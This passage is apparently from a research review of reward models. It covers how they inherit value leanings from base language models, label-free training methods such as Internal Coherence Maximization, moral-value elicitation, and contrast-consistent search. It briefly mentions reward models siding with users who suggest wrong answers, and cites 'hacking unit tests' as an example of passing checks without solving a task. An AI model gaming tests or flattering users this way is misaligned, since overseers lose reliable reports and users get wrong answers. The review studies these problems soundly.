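The figure of 100,000 isn't a general threshold. The team also trained a reward model based on Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-3B, and it favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model did not narrow during the 77,000-pair run, and its gaps with both other models remained at the largest data size. There was also a large gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based models that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Data quantity is not the only difference between those models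 and the team's, because the other researchers used a method that deliberately preserves the language model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings.

Christian and colleagues don't establish how a bias in a language model's word probabilities carries over to a reward model, whose scoring layer usually starts out random. Plausibly, the language model supplies the features, and the labels teach the scoring layer which features go with winning answers. Few preference pairs compare freedom with love, so the reward model has to extend what it learned from ordinary answers to these words. Reward models built on language models that organise the words differently will extend it differently.

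Work on other biases fits this account. *SteerRM* (2026) identified internal features for text formatting in one reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Suppressing the same features in five other reward models with the same base improved their accuracy on hard comparisons, where formatting tends to mislead. The features' effect on the score varied between models, though, so reward models seem to inherit the features but learn later how much to weight them.

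The labels and the training recipe can also matter more than the language model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measures how often reward models side with a user who suggests a wrong answer, on questions the models otherwise get right. Two eight-billion-parameter reward models trained with the same recipe, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen, did so 31% and 24% of the time. Another developer's reward model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, did so 58% of the time. Changing the recipe therefore made a much bigger difference than changing the language model. However, this rests on one comparison of each kind, and the study was not designed to trace where the bias came from.

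Several limits affect how far all the controlled runs generalise. The models have only two or three billion parameters, and the published results track a single question. The runs also start from instruction-tuned models, so they show what reward models inherit from the language model as a whole, including whatever its developers did after pretraining. One-word answers also give only limited evidence about values. In the 2025 study, searches for high-scoring answers of two and nine tokens gave qualitatively similar results, but nobody has shown that a preference for the word "freedom" predicts how a reward model ranks two long, thoughtful answers to a real question.

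### Is there a reward function inside every language model?

*Generalist Reward Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond inheritance and argues that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a usable reward function, which developers can extract without further training. If so, a reward model would need no preference labels.

Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour on the assumption that the behaviour pursues the goal well. Here the behaviour is writing, and the people who wrote the training text are the experts. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Li and colleagues prove that the logits that best predict the text also solve a standard inverse reinforcement learning problem. When they convert the logits into a reward for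 each token and add these up over a whole answer, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving

r(y) = α log π(y) + a constant for the prompt

where α is a positive number that sets how much randomness the experts' choices contain. More probable answers get higher rewards. This is the implicit reward from the previous derivation, with α in place of τ and a starting model that treats all answers of the same length as equally likely.

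The mathematics is sound, but the proof that this reward matches the true one relies on an assumption to link "probable" to "good": that the experts already choose their words optimally for the true reward, apart from the randomness. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this means choosing the planner in advance. But much of the text on the internet is careless, mistaken or malicious. If most people who write about a subject repeat the same error, the error gets a higher reward than the correction.

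The theorem's guarantee is also weak for answers of ordinary length. It bounds the difference between the true and the inferred preference probabilities by αHε/2, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the model's largest error in log-probability on any token in any context. With α = 1 and an answer of 400 tokens, the bound is 200ε. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.005. The model's probability would then have to be within about half a percent of the experts' true probability for every token in every context, however rare.

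The method nevertheless did well on RM-Bench, a test of choosing the better of two answers. It scored 70.2%, against 70.1% for the best of four trained reward models and 64.6% for the best method that prompted the same language model for a verdict. It was strong on chat (84.7%) and safety (91.2%) but close to chance on mathematics (56.7%) and code (53.2%). But the language model in this test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is instruction-tuned, so its probabilities already reflect somebody's choice of good assistant behaviour. The result therefore doesn't show that pretraining alone provides a good reward function.

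Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they treat as a base model, against its own implicit reward, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. This supports the idea that a model's probabilities contain a useful signal, at least where the typical solution is often correct. The result may not extend to questions of value, where the most typical answer may only be the most common opinion.

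Another experiment by Li and colleagues counts against the idea of a single hidden reward function. They gave the model a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that described the preferences of a particular field. With an academic prompt, the model agreed with the labels on 76.9% of a set of academic preference pairs. With an entertainment prompt, it agreed on 30.4% of the same pairs, well below chance. A language model seems to contain many rankings, and the prompt helps to select one. Li and colleagues present this flexibility as an advantage, but warn that a model trained on its own reward could amplify the biases in its training data.

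Rewards based on word probabilities can also depend too much on an answer's exact wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of reward models from the same language models on the same preference data. One model in each pair used a scoring layer, and the other used the log-ratio of its probabilities before and after training. The log-ratio models were more sensitive to wording and usually did worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, although they matched or beat the others on new subjects such as mathematics and code. Raising the log-ratio reward of one answer can lower that of another answer with the same meaning. They tested trained log-ratios, not the raw probabilities that Li and colleagues use, but raw probabilities also depend on exact wording. A scoring layer uses the model's internal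 features instead, so pretraining may be more useful as a source of features than as a source of ready-made rewards.

### What later training changes

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) find that the values a language model expresses depend heavily on how it is trained after pretraining. They tracked how four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families answered 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion as training continued, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Training on demonstrations changed these stances quickly. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers,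 its share of supporting answers rose by about 15 points and its share of neutral answers hardly rose.

Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the models' stances comparatively little, although one method still raised support on climate change by 27 points. To find out why, Bhatia and colleagues examined the data and found that the winning and losing answers in most pairs took similar stances and differed mainly in style, tone or length. When they built pairs whose answers took opposite sides, one common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), shifted the models' stances. DPO puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, so the language model learns directly from labeled pairs. Reinforcement learning against a separate reward model still barely moved the stances, probably because the Kullback–Leibler penalty kept the language model near its starting point.

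This work complicates the claim about pretraining but doesn't contradict it. Bhatia and colleagues studied the models' own answers, not reward scores, and deliberately left pretraining out. A reward model inherits from the language model its developers start with, which has usually already been trained on demonstrations. Their finding about the data may also help explain why the gap between Llama and Gemma lasts so long. If the labeled pairs differ mostly in style, training on them would do little to change a reward model's ranking of values.

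In a more recent study, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), later training played a still larger role. The researchers trained three base models on answers to opinion surveys, varying the share of answers that matched each of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. The models often exaggerated the majority view in their training data, and the sequence of training methods affected this more than the choice of model did. A second round of training on demonstrations, with a balanced mix of answers, could remove a lean created by earlier training from any starting point. DPO on the same mix left most of the lean in place, and undoing a strong lean with DPO took a clear majority of opposing answers. These leanings were created by the researchers' own training, and may be easier to shift than ones a model absorbed from trillions of tokens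 of text.

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also followed models through later training, but their results are closer to those of Christian and colleagues. They described awkward situations, such as having to comment on a friend's bad cake, and asked language models what the speaker would say. From the choices they estimated how much weight each model put on being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. They trained Qwen and Llama models with every combination of two preference datasets and two methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. One dataset made both models more informative than the other did, but Qwen and Llama mostly kept their different profiles to the end.

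One exception was the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker tries to project. Reinforcement learning brought all four combinations of model and dataset to a similar value on this measure, but DPO did not. All eight runs began with instruction-tuned models, so Murthy and colleagues can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues' controlled runs have the same limitation.

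### From supplied labels to the model's own

No reward model in these experiments labeled its own training data. Christian and colleagues used existing preference labels, which come from outside the model and can correct it. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about reward models that train on their own labels.

The inference is still reasonable. A self-training reward model typically starts from far fewer seed labels than the 100,000 pairs it took to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma. It may then train on hundreds of thousands of pseudo-labels, but these come from its own scores, so they can't correct it from outside as human labels would. Where the seed labels don't cover a value, the pseudo-labels will probably follow the pretraining prior.

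Results from Liu and colleagues hint that such labels can carry values even when they aren't about values. They had a Llama model with a known political, educational or religious lean answer 5,000 questions from each of three test sets, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on the answers. In every combination they tried, the smaller models moved towards the larger model's lean. However, the smaller models learned from another model's written answers, whereas a self-training reward model learns only from its own choices between two answers.

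A fairly simple direct test would be to start one reward model from Llama and another from Gemma, give them the same seed labels and pool of unlabeled pairs, and measure the gap between agency and communion after every round. If the gap persisted or widened, the pretraining prior would be supplying part of the value signal throughout the loop. If it closed, that would mean the seed labels and the pool can override the prior even when the model does most of the labeling.

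## Can a reward model be trained with no preference labels at all?

Yes, a reward model can be trained without a person marking which of two answers is better. The best-known method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025). A base model labels a set of examples, a search procedure adjusts the labels until they fit together, and developers then train the model on the adjusted labels.

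Confidence and consistency alone aren't enough to distinguish a ranking from its reverse. ICM avoids this problem by phrasing the judgment in words such as "helpful", which the base model learned to use from its training text. People still choose those words, along with several other things that affect the outcome.

### Judgments as sentences to complete

A base model only continues text, so Wen and colleagues turn each judgment into an unfinished sentence. In one example from the Alpaca dataset, a user asks for a medium-level sudoku puzzle. In response A, the assistant claims to have attached one, and in response B, it explains how a sudoku grid works. The prompt includes the claim that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B and ends with "I think this Claim is". The label is "True" or "False", whichever the model gives a higher probability as the next word. A second prompt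 contains the opposite claim about the same two responses.

Base models do little better than guessing when they judge single claims. The Llama models in the study scored about 50% on Alpaca and 48% on GSM8K, where the claims concern solutions to school mathematics problems. They scored 60% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Base models usually do better with few-shot prompting, where the prompt first shows them other labeled examples. Without human labels, the model has to label these examples itself, and ICM searches for a good set of labels.

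### Scoring a set of labels

ICM gives every set of labeled examples D a score:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels. To compute it, the algorithm hides one label, shows the model all the other labeled examples, and records the log probability the model gives the hidden label. It repeats this for every example and adds up the results. Each log probability is zero if the model is certain of the hidden label and negative otherwise, so a score close to zero means the labels follow a pattern the model can easily recognize.

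I(D) counts logical inconsistencies. "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true for a preference pair, nor can two different answers to the same GSM8K problem. The weight α sets how much predictability counts relative to consistency. Wen and colleagues start α at 50 and reduce it to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels.

Without the rule, the search can easily get a high score by labeling every example "True". The model will then predict "True" for the next example with near certainty, but the labels will be useless.

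Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing the checks without solving the task. The rule requires the first two labels to differ and the last two to differ, which leaves four of the 16 possible labelings. Wen and colleagues expect the labeling False, True, False, True to score highest, because the second and fourth claims support each other and a base model will assign a higher probability to both being true than to both being false. The invented probabilities below show how the score works with α = 50.

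| Labels of claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.98 | −0.08 | 4 | −8.0 |

The first two rows are exact reverses of each other, and both satisfy the rule. Only what the base model has learned about the word "harmless" distinguishes them. If all four claims used "harmful" instead, the same procedure should favour the second row.

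In this example the all-True labeling gets the best score. It breaks the rule for both pairs of claims, and the formula counts each clash once in each order, but the total penalty of 4 is small next to 50 times the log-probabilities. Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone leaves many inconsistent labels, so their search repairs inconsistencies directly as well as penalising them.

### The search, step by step

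A set of 2,048 examples has 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible labelings, far too many to score. ICM instead builds up a labeled set gradually:

1. Choose a few examples, typically eight, give them random labels and repair any inconsistencies.
2. Choose another example. It may already have a label, so the search can correct earlier mistakes. Unlabeled examples that the rule links to labeled ones have about 100 times the usual chance of selection.
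3. Show the model all the other labeled examples, and give the chosen example whichever label the model finds more probable.
4. Repair inconsistencies. For two clashing labels, try every combination that the rule allows and take the one with the highest U.
5. Compare the new score with the old one. If the change Δ is positive, keep the new labels. If it is negative, keep them with probability e^(Δ/T).

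The temperature T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on, so the algorithm accepts many harmful changes early and few later. This idea comes from simulated annealing, a standard search method that uses early randomness to avoid settling on a poor solution.

Suppose the model gives a new label a probability of 0.9 and adding it leaves the other labels exactly as predictable as before. P(D) changes by ln 0.9 = −0.105, so with α = 50 the score falls by 5.3. At the initial temperature, the algorithm keeps this label 59% of the time, but after 1,000 steps the temperature is about 1.3 and the chance is below 2%. Late in the search, the algorithm will usually keep a new label only if it makes the other labels easier to predict. The algorithm does the repair before the comparison, so a correct new label can overturn an older wrong one that contradicts it.

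### Agreement with the benchmark labels

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned each base model on its own labels and tested it on new examples. They used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for the other two tasks. The table compares the results with those of models trained on labels from people or benchmarks, models trained on labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and contrast-consistent search, which relies on consistency and confidence.

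| Test | ICM | Human or golden labels | GPT-4o labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (golden) | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (golden) | 75.1% | 67.0% |

Contrast-consistent search did worst even though the researchers used the test labels to choose the better of its two orientations. On Alpaca it was barely above chance.

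The Alpaca result matters most for reward models because it is the only one of the three tests that uses preference pairs. The human training labels came from one annotator per pair, while the test labels were majority votes of four people. ICM therefore agreed with the majority slightly more often than a model trained on individual opinions did. This is plausible, since a model trained on text by millions of writers might also average out personal quirks. But the test set has only 933 examples, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and both models disagreed with the majority on nearly a third of the examples.

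The TruthfulQA result relied partly on labels. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), point out that its consistency rule used the correct answers, because it forced answers to the same question to share a label whenever their golden labels matched. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four have the same golden label, so if the model correctly labels one as wrong, the rule forces the same label on the others. The Alpaca rule doesn't use the correct answers, because it only requires opposite labels for opposite claims.

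In another test, the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached 79.7%, against 80.5% for golden labels and about 60% for five human annotators. Label-free training is attractive for tasks like this, where a model may pick up patterns that people miss. But the researchers could check that the model was right and the annotators wrong only because the author's sex was on record. They couldn't do the same for a disagreement about which answer is more helpful.

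### Noise, bad starts and the missing rule

Three further experiments help show which parts of ICM matter. In one, Wen and colleagues randomly flipped enough correct labels to match the accuracy of ICM's labels. Few-shot prompts with these noisy labels did substantially worse than prompts with ICM's. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes are systematic, and a model will learn them more readily than scattered errors, which it can largely ignore.

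In another experiment, the search started with labels that were all wrong. On TruthfulQA, with the smaller Llama model, accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps corrected many of the bad labels. By the test proposed earlier, the starting labels supply little of the value signal here.

Without the consistency rule, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every claim the same label. The rule thus seems to matter more for preference pairs than for factual questions, perhaps because the base model is worse at judging which response people would prefer, so the search settles on identical labels.

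### Simpler methods and a failed rerun

Shrivastava and colleagues tested how much of ICM's success depends on its scoring and search. They first tried few-shot prompts with randomly labeled examples. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within one percentage point of prompts with golden labels. A random label contains no information about which response is better, so the example probably helped by showing the model the task and the form of the answer. Random labels were less effective on GSM8K, where accuracy leveled off at about 61%, compared with about 68% for 16 examples with golden labels.

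Bootstrapping uses the model's predictions from one round as the example labels for the next. Combined with the consistency rule, it closed 83% to 100% of the gap between prompts without examples and prompts with many golden labels. Fine-tuning on the resulting labels closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap. The elaborate search therefore seems unnecessary on these datasets. It is also slow, because every step recomputes the predictability of all the labels collected so far. Labeling 256 examples with the larger Llama took hours on four high-end processors, whereas bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

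Part of the original improvement may come from the prompts in Wen and colleagues' code, which ended with a space. Llama's tokens for words usually include the space before them, so in ordinary text a separate space tends to come before a number. Removing the trailing space improved accuracy a little without examples and more with randomly labeled ones. The base models may have been better at these tasks than their near-chance scores suggested.

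Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM itself. They ran the official code on Alpaca with settings that the original researchers confirmed. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled all 256 examples. On the blog task, it peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. A developer without golden labels has no reliable way to tell when accuracy has peaked and the search should stop. They mention that other researchers had similar problems, so the published accuracies may depend on details that nobody has yet identified.

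More data didn't solve the problem. When the training sets grew from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, models trained on golden labels gained roughly 10 percentage points. Models that kept relabeling their own data mostly gained nothing, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55% within one or two passes. Labeling the data once and keeping those labels prevented the collapse, but the extra examples still brought no benefit. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM at this scale. In their explanation, a small run mainly draws out knowledge the model already has, while a large run with golden labels also adds new knowledge.

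### Why coherent labels might be correct

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, which is the probability of the first answer, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. ICM optimises a closely related quantity, but it predicts each label from all the others, not just from earlier ones.

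Their main theorem concerns a learner with N correct labels and many unlabeled questions. The learner chooses the set of answers π with the highest value of

accuracy on the N labels − √[(−2 log₂ P(π) + c) / 2N]

where P(π) is the probability of the whole set under some prior and c depends only on how reliable the guarantee has to be. Answers that are improbable together get a larger penalty. Qiu and colleagues prove that the prior closest to the process that generates the correct answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of this kind, and they argue that a pretrained language model is the closest one available. In their words, "the supervised signal is already embedded in the pretrained prior".

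This describes well where ICM's information comes from, but it only weakly supports using no labels. The number of labels N is in the penalty's denominator, so the penalty grows without limit as N approaches zero and the guarantee becomes empty. Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture for the label-free case. The theory also takes as given the process that generates correct answers. That is uncontroversial for school mathematics, but for preferences somebody has to decide whose choices count as correct before anyone can ask how close a pretrained model comes to them.

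### An assistant trained from 5,000 self-labeled pairs

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Thousands of real conversations are too long to fit into one prompt, so the team replaced few-shot prompting with fine-tuning. The base model first labels every example directly. Where labels clash, the algorithm keeps the one with the highest confidence and changes the others to agree with it. It then splits the data into several parts. For each part, it trains a copy of the model on all the others and uses that copy to relabel the part left out. It merges the new labels, trains the main model on them, and repeats the cycle.

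This is a self-training loop with no seed labels. It has no confidence threshold, but it does use confidence to choose between two conflicting labels. The copy of the model that relabels an example has not just trained on that example's old label, so a wrong label has some chance to change.

The team created 5,000 preference pairs with the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". A Claude 4 Sonnet base model labeled the pairs and became the reward model. For comparison, the team trained a second reward model on the kind of high-quality human labels Anthropic uses for its products.

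On RewardBench, ICM reward models averaged 79% when built on Claude 4 Sonnet and 69% when built on the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. Compared with training on 5,000 human labels, ICM did slightly better for Haiku but worse for Sonnet. Much of Sonnet's deficit came from difficult chat questions and a set of mathematics questions, where most of the reward models were close to chance and the one trained on human labels reached 66%. The human labels therefore contained something that ICM did not extract from the base model. With 5,000 unlabeled pairs, ICM beat training on only 512 human labels by 6% for Sonnet and 15.2% for Haiku.

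The team then used each Sonnet reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning over 250,000 episodes of mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks. They compared the assistants by scoring their answers to the RewardBench prompts with a reward model that Anthropic had built for production on a larger model, Claude 4 Opus. The two assistants had about the same average score, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. It also reached a given score on chat about 2.5 times as quickly.

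Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were especially good for mathematics and code, where answers are easier to check. The gains on chat and safety are harder to interpret. The Opus reward model reflects Anthropic's existing standards, so a high score means the assistant behaves in ways Anthropic already rewards. It is also related to the model under test. If reward models inherit biases from pretraining, two built on similar Claude base models may agree partly for that reason. Having human raters, or a reward model from an unrelated family, make the comparison would help separate these explanations.

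### Moral judgments

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested ICM on moral questions with four base models: two Llama models, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. Their first test used 2,024 claims, such as that it's polite to quit a job with no notice, from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday behaviour. ICM's labels agreed with the crowdworkers' at least 81% of the time for every model. Without examples in the prompt, the smaller Llama was barely above chance and the larger one reached about 75%.

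Results varied more on ETHICS, a benchmark that divides its questions by moral theory. On commonsense morality, which includes cases such as feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog, ICM raised the smaller Llama from 65% to 86% and Mistral from 67% to 96%. On duty and fairness, the smaller Llama rose from about 58% to 80%. On utilitarianism, the smaller Llama rose only from 52% to 60%, and Mistral from 49% to 60%.

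Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low utilitarian scores to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The format may matter too, since this was the only one of the four tasks that compared two statements, which is also how reward models usually work. In one example, someone spends an afternoon playing hide-and-seek with a younger brother, who either giggles whenever he is caught or gets tired enough to nap without whining. The prompt follows a question about which statement is "more useful" with a claim that one is "more pleasant", and a model could reasonably judge the two differently.

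The third test applied each of 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to 213 groups of people, for a total of 8,094 statements. ICM mislabeled 4.1% of them, compared with 11.97% for base models without examples and 9.85% for chat models. The improvement was smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

An error here means failing to affirm a right for some group, or accepting a statement that denies one. All the models made fewer errors on statements about what people should have than on statements about what they do have, so a model that rejected a statement may sometimes have been describing how a group is actually treated. The test also suits ICM unusually well, because the correct answer to each statement is the same for every group and ICM rewards labels that follow a simple pattern across similar examples. Some of the improvement may therefore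 come from more uniform answers rather than better moral judgment, although the test was designed to encourage treating groups alike.

In all three tests, accuracy means agreement with labels that particular people chose. English-speaking crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote and checked the ETHICS scenarios, and the benchmark's creators discarded ambiguous ones. Some longer cases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Norm Bank's creators present it as a record of what participants thought, not as a standard of right conduct. An accuracy of 81% on Norm Bank shows that a base model can predict these people's opinions fairly well. The same answers might score lower against labels from people with other views. Filtering out disputed cases also leaves the questions on which people mostly agree, which should be the easiest for a model trained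 on people's writing.

Related methods give little warning when a question has no agreed answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed mathematics solutions with liberal and conservative political claims, and looked for methods that would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics. They tested bootstrapping and several probes of a model's internal features, but not ICM. None succeeded, and the methods were about as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics. A confidence threshold in a self-training loop could therefore admit contested value judgments as easily as mathematics solutions.

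Alizadeh and colleagues then trained a reward model using a procedure much like the loop described at the start. They started with 4,000 Norm Bank examples labeled by ICM instead of humans. They trained a Mistral-based reward model on these examples, used it to pseudo-label the rest of the roughly 199,000 examples, and trained a final reward model on the whole set. The final model reached 71.3% to 75.4% accuracy on held-out judgments, close to the accuracy of a counterpart trained on human labels.

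### Preferences from the order of text

Another way to avoid preference labels is to build preference pairs from the structure of documents. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, cut web pages about mathematics into passages and split each passage in two. They used the first half as the prompt, its true continuation as the winning answer, and the continuations of other passages as the losing answers. They then trained a reward model on these pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

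Training on only 11 million tokens raised scores on RewardBench 2, a harder version of RewardBench, by up to 7.7 points on average and 16.1 points on mathematics. Safety scores rose by 5.4 points, even though the training text was about mathematics. The method treats whatever an author wrote next as the better answer. This is often a reasonable guide to quality when the text contains correct solutions, but it would also reward a prejudiced continuation of a prejudiced text.

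Small decisions about the text had large effects. Fan and colleagues found an average gain of 7.7 points when they allowed splits in the middle of a sentence, but only 0.8 when they split only between sentences. They suggest that mid-sentence splits left more passages from the same document in each batch, which made the losing continuations harder to reject. Switching to a different collection of mathematics pages reduced the gain from 7.7 to 5.3 points. All these figures are the highest gains reached at any point in training, and finding that point requires a labeled benchmark.

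### What people still choose

None of these methods removes human judgment from training. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues on Anthropic's research blog, acknowledges that ICM gives developers limited control over a model's behaviour and still needs human input such as a task description or a constitution.

For the Claude assistant, the task description was the phrase "helpful, harmless, and honest", which picks out one of the many ways the base model could sort answers. The phrase doesn't cover cases where the most helpful answer is slightly harmful or the most honest one is unkind, so those depend on the base model's own associations. It also can't convey a taste that the model wouldn't connect with it, such as a preference for poems about the sun. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) shows how much can depend on the description.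 It applies ICM to a single base model to infer the labels that personas with different values would give. The researchers have to specify the persona, and coherence can then help complete its opinions.

People also chose the consistency rule, which was necessary for Alpaca. The rule requires every pair to have exactly one winner, so the model can't label two answers as equally good. Because every claim appears alongside its opposite, the rule also guarantees that half of the claims are true. This balance helps prevent the search from giving every claim the same label, but it comes from how people arranged the data.

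People also chose the 5,000 pairs for the reward model to judge and the tasks the assistant then trained on. Somebody also has to decide what counts as success. Anthropic's team used a production reward model, while Alizadeh and colleagues used crowdworkers' opinions. Labeled benchmarks can also guide the choice of technical settings. The image-caption scorer described earlier trains without human preference labels, but Li and colleagues used a labeled benchmark to choose which layer of the network it reads, a choice that made a difference of 5.8 points.

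The same researchers found that a reward model with a higher benchmark score isn't necessarily more useful. They retrained the reward model on captions from the model it was meant to improve, using an automatic check for objects that weren't in the image. When the retrained reward model picked the best of 16 captions, the rate of these errors was 5.1 points lower than in the captioning model's default captions. But its accuracy on a standard reward benchmark was 61.5%, while two earlier reward models that had not reduced the errors scored 66.9% and 68.2%.

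## Which idea of "better" is chosen when several fit the data?

A phrase such as "helpful, harmless, and honest" leaves a model many ways to sort a pool of answers. It could favour the longer answer, the more polite one or the one that agrees with the user, and each rule would give confident, consistent labels. The rule it settles on depends on salience, meaning how readily the model uses a feature to sort unlabeled examples.

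### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues built one test that they expected their label-free method, ICM, to fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the researchers kept the pairs in which only one poem used the word "sun" and labeled that poem the better one. They then asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama base model which poem was better, without mentioning the sun. ICM did no better than random guessing.

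The model almost certainly noticed the word "sun". If the claim had been "Poem A mentions the sun", the same procedure would probably have labeled nearly every pair correctly. But the model had no link between that word and "better", so salience depends on the task description as well as on the model. Even with a score near 50%, the model may have sorted the poems coherently by rhythm or imagery rather than labeling them at random, and nothing in the labels would have shown that it was using the wrong standard.

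No developer would expect a model to infer such a private taste. It is more worrying if a model has learned the intended concept and the prompt names it, but it still sorts by something else. Most of the evidence on this comes from studies of truth, where researchers can check the answers.

### Searching for truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) dates from 2022, when Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed it as a way to find out what a model knows even when its output is false. A model that imitates human writing may repeat common misconceptions, for example. CCS ignores the model's output and uses its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes a text. It has four steps:

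1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. This removes the obvious difference that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No".
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that turns an activation φ into a probability σ(θ·φ + b) that the text is true. Training adjusts only the weights θ and the number b, and leaves the language model unchanged.

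Write p₊ for the probability that the "Yes" version is true and p₋ for the probability that the "No" version is true. The loss for one question is

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term measures consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second measures confidence, since one of the two should be close to 0.

| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
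| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows show why the loss needs both terms. Each scores perfectly on one term while giving the same useless answer to every question. The last two rows show the sign symmetry again. Burns and colleagues handled it by reporting whichever orientation was more accurate. They mention that conjunctions could settle the orientation without labels, presumably because "A and B" is true less often than A alone. Comparisons between two answers have no obvious equivalent.

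Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any general bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues argued that CCS works because truth obeys consistency rules that few other features in a network obey. They also argued that truth is salient, because a much simpler method did almost as well. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, reached 70.1% when applied to the differences between the activations for the "Yes" and "No" versions.

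The PCA result also counts against their first argument. PCA doesn't use consistency, so the consistency rule may contribute little. Both methods may have worked because truth happened to be the most prominent difference between the two versions in these datasets.

### Any feature can satisfy the loss

A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that the CCS loss can't single out truth. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can give p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. Every question then falls into one of the last two rows of the table, so the loss is zero. With 1,000 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and each can reach zero loss.

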